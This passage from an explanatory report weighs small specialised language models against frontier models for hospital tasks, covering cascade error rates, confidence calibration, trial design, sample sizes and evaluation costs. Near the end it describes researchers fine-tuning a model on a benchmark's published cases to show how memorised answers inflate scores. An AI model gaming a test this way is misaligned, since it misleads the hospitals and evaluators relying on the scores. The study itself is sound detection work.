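Here e_S and e_L are the small and large models' error rates over all cases. D is 1 if the software passes a case to the large model and 0 if it doesn't, while E_S and E_L are 1 when the small or large model is wrong. The first two terms give the error rate if the software chose cases at random. The last term lowers that rate when the software tends to pass on the small model's mistakes. The term before the last raises it if those cases are also hard for the large model.

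Suppose a registry has 10,000 reports. The small model would get 800 wrong and the large one 300. The software passes 2,000 reports to the large model, including 600 of the small model's 800 mistakes, and the large model gets 150 of those 2,000 wrong. The cascade therefore makes 350 mistakes, or 3.5%: the small model's remaining 200 plus the large model's 150. The formula gives the same answer: 0.064 + 0.006 + 0.009 − 0.044 = 0.035. If the software had chosen 2,000 reports at random, the error rate would have been 7%.

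Suppose the small model and the check together cost 0.1 cents a report and the large model costs 1 cent. The cascade then costs 0.3 cents a report and saves $70 over the 10,000 reports, but it makes 50 more mistakes than the large model alone. If correcting a mistake costs more than $1.40, the registry would do better to send every report to the large model.

Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades on hard mathematics questions and found an even lower limit. If speed didn't matter, the large model alone was usually better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. They estimated the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis at a few hundred dollars, based on malpractice payouts. The true figure is probably much higher, because payouts leave out the harm to patients who never sue.

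A cascade is more accurate than the large model alone only if the small model makes fewer mistakes than the large model would on the cases it doesn't pass on. In *Automatic Posology Structuration* (2025), a small extraction tool turned written dosage instructions into structured data with 85% accuracy, and a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash did so with 84%. When the tool's confidence was below 0.8, the software also ran Gemini and kept the answer with the higher confidence. This raised accuracy to 91%, presumably because the two models tended to make different mistakes.

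### When the small model is confidently wrong

Cascades often rely on the small model's confidence, which can be badly misleading. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 medical exam questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The last column shows how many mistakes a cascade would have caught by passing on answers with a stated confidence below 80%.

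| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 2 of 251 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 14 of 125 |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 69 of 86 |

With Mistral-7B, the cascade would have let through almost every mistake. Both small models are old, and the team ran them at 4 bits per parameter, so newer ones may do better. Using a larger model may not be enough to fix the problem, since *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger versions of open models were still overconfident when answering questions about medical images.

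A hospital can correct a model's average confidence and may still be unable to identify which answers are wrong. If software lowered all of Mistral's confidence scores from 99% to 50%, the average would be right, but the scores would be useless for choosing cases because they would all be the same. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports this problem with two open-weight models. A simple adjustment removed most of the error in their confidence scores, but withholding the least certain answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

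A model's internal probabilities can be more informative than its stated confidence. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answer from the choices and added an "insufficient information" option, Llama-3-8B chose that option only 16% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 97%, but the average probability it assigned to its chosen answer was 28%. A hospital that runs an open-weight model can see these probabilities, which some rented models don't provide.

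Another option is to ask the model the same question several times. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula suggest using agreement between the answers to decide which cases to escalate. This saves little if the answers rarely all agree. Suppose a model is right 77% of the time, and its five answers all agree on 15% of the questions it gets right and 1% of those it gets wrong. The unanimous answers would be about 98% correct, but they would cover only 12% of the questions, so the hospital would have to escalate the other 88%.

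Tests of cascades on medical exam questions have been disappointing. Fanconi and van der Schaar paired Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and used either model to check whether the smaller one's answer was right. Checking with the larger model clearly helped on easy science questions, but on medical questions the cascade was not clearly better than passing questions to the larger model at random.

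Software can also pick a model before any model has answered, which avoids paying for two answers. *MedRouter* (2026) tested several standard methods of doing this with a pool of medical models. The methods averaged 40.9% to 42.6% on eight sets of questions, so a hospital would have done better to find the best model in the pool, which averaged 43.6%, and use it for everything.

### A cascade that writes clinical notes

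In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade for writing clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B and ran it on a single desktop-class machine. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each note for invented facts, missing information and material in the wrong section, so the system didn't rely on Gemma's confidence. If Gemma failed to produce an acceptable note in three attempts, the software passed the conversation to GPT-4.1.

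Gemma wrote acceptable notes for 188 of 250 conversations, and the software passed the other 62 on to the next model. The cascade produced 249 acceptable notes, compared with 246 when GPT-4.1 wrote them all. Two of the three extra notes came from conversations about trauma and self-harm that GPT-4.1's provider had refused to process.

Most of Gemma's success depended on the checks. Only 27% of its first attempts were acceptable, compared with 75% of GPT-4.1's. The checks were also expensive, because each round took about 15 requests to Claude and Gemma needed more rounds than GPT-4.1.

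| Cost of 250 notes | GPT-4.1 only | Gemma, then GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with GPT-4.1 | $2.50 | $0.73 |
| Checking with Claude | $26.78 | $50.31 |
| Total | $29.28 | $51.04 |

The cascade saved $1.77 on writing but added $23.53 to the cost of checking. These figures leave out the cost of running Gemma, so the cascade's real extra cost was slightly higher. Fatehi and colleagues calculate that the cascade would save money overall with a more expensive writer and a cheaper checker, but they don't know how far a hospital could downgrade the checker before it missed too many errors. The cascade also did little for privacy, because every conversation still went to Claude.

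The conversations were synthetic and no clinician judged the notes, so the acceptance rates show only how often Claude accepted them. By the same standard, Claude accepted only 32% of the dataset's own reference notes and rejected the rest mostly for leaving out required details. The test shows that a cascade can work as designed, but a hospital would need clinicians to review both accepted and rejected notes before relying on it.

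### Choosing for the three tasks

Published studies broadly support matching the method to the task. Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*. They recommend fine-tuning for narrow classification and retrieval for questions that depend on guidelines. They judged 25 of the studies to be at high risk of bias and only one at low risk, so a hospital can treat these recommendations as starting points for its own testing.

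| Task | Start with | If that isn't good enough | Measure before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting readmission | Gradient-boosted trees | A fine-tuned local language model | Returning patients found among those staff can contact |
| Extracting tumour stage | Text-matching rules | A small general model, then a larger one or registry staff | Errors for each code, including in accepted answers |
| Answering drug questions | A frontier model with guideline search | A pharmacist or specialist | Dangerous errors and omissions, as judged by clinicians |

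To predict readmission, the hospital should first train a tree-based model on its coded records, then test whether a local language model that reads the notes finds more of the patients who return. NYU Langone discharges about 240 patients a day. Suppose its nurses could phone 24 of them. If 8 of the tree-based model's 24 highest-risk patients returned, and 9 of the language model's 24 did, the language model would find about 365 more returning patients a year. The hospital could then decide whether that was worth the extra upkeep. Jiang and colleagues report that Lang1's predicted risks matched actual readmission rates well, but that its performance varied moderately between patient groups. Another hospital would have to check both on its own records.

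A language model can also handle the free-text notes while another model makes the prediction. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes a system of this kind for diagnosing appendicitis in children, in which a conventional trained model makes the diagnosis. The system performed best overall, including on outside data, and kept missed cases to a minimum. The same arrangement might suit readmission prediction if important facts, such as whether a patient lives alone, appear only in the notes.

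Tumour staging suits a cascade because software can do much of the checking at almost no cost. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a system for discharge summaries that uses the simplest tool able to handle each section. For some sections, it applies fixed rules and calls a language model only if the result fails a check. A registry could do the same, using rules for reports that state the code plainly and a small open-weight model for the rest. Software would confirm that the chosen code is on the list and appears in the report, and the registry would pass failures to a larger model or a member of staff.

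Those checks would miss a real code copied from the wrong place, such as an earlier biopsy mentioned in the same report, so staff should also review a sample of accepted answers. If the registry already has thousands of coded reports, it should test a fine-tuned encoder as well. It may need a different model if the stage must be deduced rather than copied from the report. *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs* found that models that had not been fine-tuned did worse when they had to deduce the stage, but that fine-tuned small open models matched or beat large commercial ones.

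For the doctor's drug question, the hospital should start with a frontier model that searches current guidelines and shows the passages it used. The question needs broad knowledge, a wrong answer can kill a patient, and the volume is too low for a local server to save money. A cascade would save perhaps a cent per question and risk a wrong answer that the small model gives with high confidence. Patel and colleagues report studies in which retrieval raised accuracy on guideline-based tasks from 71% to 92% and from 79% to 95%. It helped large reasoning models less consistently, so the hospital should test the frontier model with and without the search.

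A hospital should also test the service exactly as doctors will use it, because the model that answers may not be the one the hospital chose. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions During the Initial Claude Fable 5* put 500 health questions to Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. Safety filters redirected 243 of them to another model and cut off 21 other answers partway through, so Fable 5 fully answered only 236. These were consumers' questions, and Anthropic may have changed the filters since. Even so, a hospital should record which model answers each question and have a backup in case an answer doesn't arrive. The backup could be a small local model with the same guideline search. In one radiology study that Patel and colleagues cite, adding retrieval to a local model cut its hallucination rate from 8% to zero.

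## What evidence would settle the choice?

A hospital can find out which model suits its patients this year by testing models on its own records. But neither such tests nor the published studies can settle whether small specialised models should be the normal choice in medicine.

Many comparisons of models rely on exam scores, which are a poor guide to harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of 31 models' advice with their results on well-known tests. Safety had no significant correlation with scores on MedQA, a test made up of US medical licensing questions. The best predictor was LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, but it left about 59% of the variation in safety unexplained.

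Studies also rarely prepare competing models equally. Lang1 received more preparation than the models it was compared with, and *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, a Swiss study of three open-weight models, has the same problem. A fine-tuned version of the smallest model wrote the best notes, but the two larger models apparently received only instructions and examples.

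New models come out faster than journals can publish studies of them. *Nature Medicine* received the comparison of frontier models with OpenEvidence on 1 December 2025 and published it on 12 June 2026, Spichak reports. Studies that follow patients take even longer and are rare. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that researchers typically evaluate these models on past cases. Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

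Reviews can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Small Language Models for Developing Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026) concludes that small models are often preferable, but its table labels 25 of its 35 studies "Placeholder" and gives no authors for them. The table lists three of these 25 as randomised trials, although the methods section says the search found none. The table's figures, such as a saving of $2.1 million a year for a 500-bed hospital, are not reliable evidence unless the studies behind them can be found.

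### The missing study

To choose a model for tumour staging, several cancer registries could compare a promising small model with the best frontier model on sale. They would assign a team to each model and give both teams the same resources, say $50,000 and 5,000 labelled reports, to use for fine-tuning, better instructions, worked examples or search. Both teams would then freeze their systems, and the registries would test them on reports written after that date, which neither model could have seen in training. At least one registry should supply test reports but no training reports, to show how well each system works on reports from a new registry.

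This comparison would show a registry which option gives better results for the money, but not whether size or preparation made the difference. To find that out, the researchers would also have to test both models before any adaptation. If the same labels improved both models equally, the improvement would be due to the labels.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Count the changes clinicians make to each answer | Hurried clinicians correct less |
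| Missed errors | Experts recheck a random sample of accepted answers | A small sample may contain few errors |
| Harmful errors | Experts grade the possible harm without knowing which model answered | Omissions are easy to overlook |
| Time | Record the time from opening a case to signing it off | Staff get faster with practice |
| Full cost | Add labelling, staff, hardware, checking and updates | Prices fall during the study |
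| Patient results | Follow patients for treatment failure, admission and death | Many other things affect them |

Evaluations need to count harmful errors separately because average scores can hide them. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. In each pair, a physician and a language model had each written a summary for the same patient. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for each group. But both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's outright.

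### How many cases would it take?

A trial that finds no significant difference between two models may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new option, here the small model, is worse by no more than a margin set in advance. The small model is non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for its extra errors lies below that margin.

If each model handles a separate group of cases, the number needed in each group, or arm, is roughly

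n = (z_α + z_β)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the error rate expected of both models and d is the margin. With z_α = 1.96 (a one-sided 2.5% test), a small model that is really worse by the full margin d has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. With z_β = 0.84 (80% power), a small model that is as accurate as the large one has an 80% chance of passing. For a 5% error rate and a margin of one percentage point, n = 7.85 × 0.095/0.0001, or about 7,450 cases in each arm.

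| Assumptions | Cases in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5% error rate, one-point margin | 7,450 |
| Same error rate, five-point margin | 300 |
| One-point margin, but the small model is really half a point worse | 31,200 |
| Dangerous errors only: 0.5% rate, margin of a tenth of a point | 78,100 |

A wide margin makes a trial cheaper, but a five-point margin would allow the error rate to double. Even the one-point margin allows up to 1,000 extra mistakes in 100,000 reports. Clinicians should therefore set the margin before the trial, based on how much harm those mistakes could do.

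A registry can cut these numbers by giving every report to both models. Only the reports that exactly one model gets wrong affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of reports and both are wrong on the same 3%. Each is then wrong alone on 2%, so exactly one is wrong on 4%, and n = 7.85 × 0.04/0.0001, or about 3,140 reports. Two separate arms would need 14,900 in total. Even if the models' mistakes were unrelated, 7,450 reports would be enough if both models read each one.

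### Why patient outcomes need randomisation

Researchers can compare two models' answers on the same report, but they can't observe how the same patient would fare if treated with each model's help. Comparing hospitals that chose different models wouldn't solve this, because their patients, staff and budgets differ too.

Comparing doctors who use AI with doctors who don't has a similar flaw. In a 2026 revision of their study, Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 101 physicians to write plans for real but anonymised cases using conventional resources, GPT-5.4 or anything they liked. They warn that comparing plans by whether physicians actually used AI does not show cause and effect, since physicians' skill and the difficulty of a case may influence who turns to AI.

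*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomise clinicians or whole institutions. Randomising patients is simpler, but clinicians may apply what they learn from the model to patients in the comparison group, which makes the model's effect harder to measure. The primer also notes that researchers can trace a corrected note to the model fairly easily, while deaths matter more but are harder to trace because they have many other causes.

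Randomising clinicians takes more patients, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results. The sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike their results are. The planners of a trial in Kenya assumed a factor of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which would raise 7,450 cases in each arm to about 11,200. If researchers randomised hospitals with 1,000 patients each, and those patients were equally alike, each arm would need about 49,000.

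### Trials in routine care

The Kenyan trial provides some of the best evidence from ordinary clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Fifty-two used a record system with an assistant built on GPT-4o, which read the notes they typed and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal. The other 51 used the same system without the assistant.

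The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a diagnosis missed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assistant's arm and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the arms were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the assistant's arm and 24 in the other.

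The officers' notes did improve. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the assistant. The assistant cost 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics.

The officers' reactions to the alerts may help explain why better notes did not lead to clearly better results. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts judged 72% of the officers' decisions about the advice to be unjustified. When clinicians disregard this much good advice, clearer alerts or better training might help patients more than a more accurate model would.

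Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The results suggest between 13 fewer and 1 additional treatment failure per 1,000 patients, which would be well within a margin of 10 additional failures per 1,000. But the team had not set a margin in advance, and one chosen after seeing the results would be easy to meet.

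An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Fewer errors therefore need not produce a measurable change in patients' health within two weeks. A small model that proved no worse than GPT-4o in these clinics would only have matched an assistant with no proven benefit for patients, so the missing study needs a third arm in which clinicians work without a language model.

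Small local models have less evidence behind them. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that runs inside a hospital in Seoul. Six physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases in a simulated record system, first by hand and then by editing the model's drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Some of that saving may come from familiarity, because the physicians had only an hour's break before writing up the same cases again. Six drafts left something out, and one described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in.

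No published trial appears to have randomised clinicians in routine care between a small local model and a frontier one. A planned Slovak trial comes closer to that comparison. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries* describes a non-inferiority trial of 786 discharges with a five-point margin. It will randomise whether a physician writes the summary alone or edits a draft from a model on the hospital's own machines. Experts who don't know which method the physician used will check the summaries for missing or false information. The registration doesn't state the model's size, and the trial has no arm with a larger model. In mid-2026 it had not started enrolling.

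### What NOHARM found about size and specialisation

NOHARM offers the most direct evidence on harmful advice, although it uses written cases rather than live care. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, experts rated how much harm could result from taking or omitting each of about 40 possible actions.

In the first version, the best model made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases and the worst in 22%. Recommending nothing would have been severely harmful in 29% of cases. Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 77% of the severe errors. The 2026 revision, which added newer models and changed the scoring, reports severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. These figures measure potential harm in selected cases, so they don't predict how many patients would be injured.

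In the first version, size did not predict how safe or complete a model's advice was. Larger models were only slightly better at avoiding actions of doubtful value. These results only weakly support small models, because the analysis covered just 31 models, relied on approximate sizes and counted any model with up to 50 billion parameters as small. It also tested the models without fine-tuning them for the task.

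In the revision, specialised services that search clinical sources before answering outperformed general models, reversing the *Nature Medicine* ranking. However, the general models did their best only when a prompt asked for completeness, while the clinical services didn't need that prompt, so preparation again affected the comparison. The result supports medical search and good product design, both of which a hospital could add to a model of any size.

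### Results that should change minds

The strongest case for small specialised models is in predicting readmission. That case would no longer hold if a frontier model, prepared with the same budget, matched a model like Lang1 on later patients at several hospitals and cost no more in total. *ClinicRealm* suggests that this could happen, but its tests were small. If frontier models also outperformed small ones on tumour staging, the main reasons left to choose a small model by default would be privacy and control.

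Frontier models should be hardest to beat on the doctor's drug question. If a small model with guideline search made dangerous errors no more often than a frontier model, and doctors caught those errors just as often, a hospital would have little clinical reason to rent the larger model. Supporters of frontier models should then accept small models for most other tasks too, except those that need even broader knowledge.

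Wasi's view that general models are intrinsically unsuited to medicine would be wrong if a general model proved safer than the best specialised model on even one high-stakes task. Moor and colleagues expect general models to largely replace task-specific ones. That prediction would look doubtful if task-specific models kept their lead through several generations of frontier models, each adapted with the same budget.

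A hospital that cannot get an acceptable contract with a provider would still need a local model, even if a trial showed that the frontier model was more accurate.

### Tasks that may never have one answer

For some tasks, experts don't agree on what a good answer is. Physicians in the Swiss study agreed poorly on the quality of discharge notes. In the Korean study, agreement on correctness was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More cases would make the average ratings more precise but would not settle whose standard is right.

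Hospitals can also want different things from the same model. In NOHARM's first version, the models and combinations that included more of the necessary actions also tended to recommend more doubtful ones. A clinic with few specialists nearby might accept extra tests to avoid missing a disease, while one with long waiting lists might not, so both could be right to choose different models.

If a rare disease brings 50 patients a year to a country's hospitals, collecting 3,140 cases would take 63 years. The best model for predicting readmission may also differ between hospitals, because a patient's return depends partly on local services, so researchers should report results for each hospital as well as the average.

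### Who could pay for repeated tests?

Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak, "What we don't have is a framework for continued evaluation". A decisive study would soon be out of date, so somebody would have to repeat it as models change.

Running a model on 3,140 cases would cost about $40, at the 1.28 cents per case that Gemini cost in the DeepLens comparison. Judging prose answers would cost about $94,000 per model if three physicians each spent five minutes on every answer, at $10 per five minutes. A hundred hospitals could share that for less than $1,000 each. Testing a new model on tumour staging would cost far less, because the registry could reuse its labels.

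Hospitals and public health services are the natural funders of these tests, since they bear the consequences of bad choices. Universities could run the tests with public grants, as they already do for some studies. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the assistant but, according to Agweyu and colleagues, had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Wu and colleagues paid for all the model use in their first version and took no money from the organisations whose models they tested, although some of the researchers consult for Google DeepMind or Meta.

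Testers also need access to the products. Wu and colleagues approached seven companies that sell clinical search services, but only two had a suitable connection and agreed to take part. Hospitals could change this by making access for independent testers a condition of purchase.

A permanent test needs private cases so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept 70% private. To see whether they could detect cheating, they fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 on the published cases. It scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed this pattern. The testers would still have to replace the private cases over time, as treatments change and cases leak.

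Measuring patient outcomes requires a longer-lasting study. Several hospitals could run a platform trial, keeping the staff, measurements and comparison group in place so that they could add new models and drop outdated ones without starting again. The researchers would compare each model's patients only with patients in the comparison group treated during the same months, so that a new guideline or a bad flu season affected both groups.
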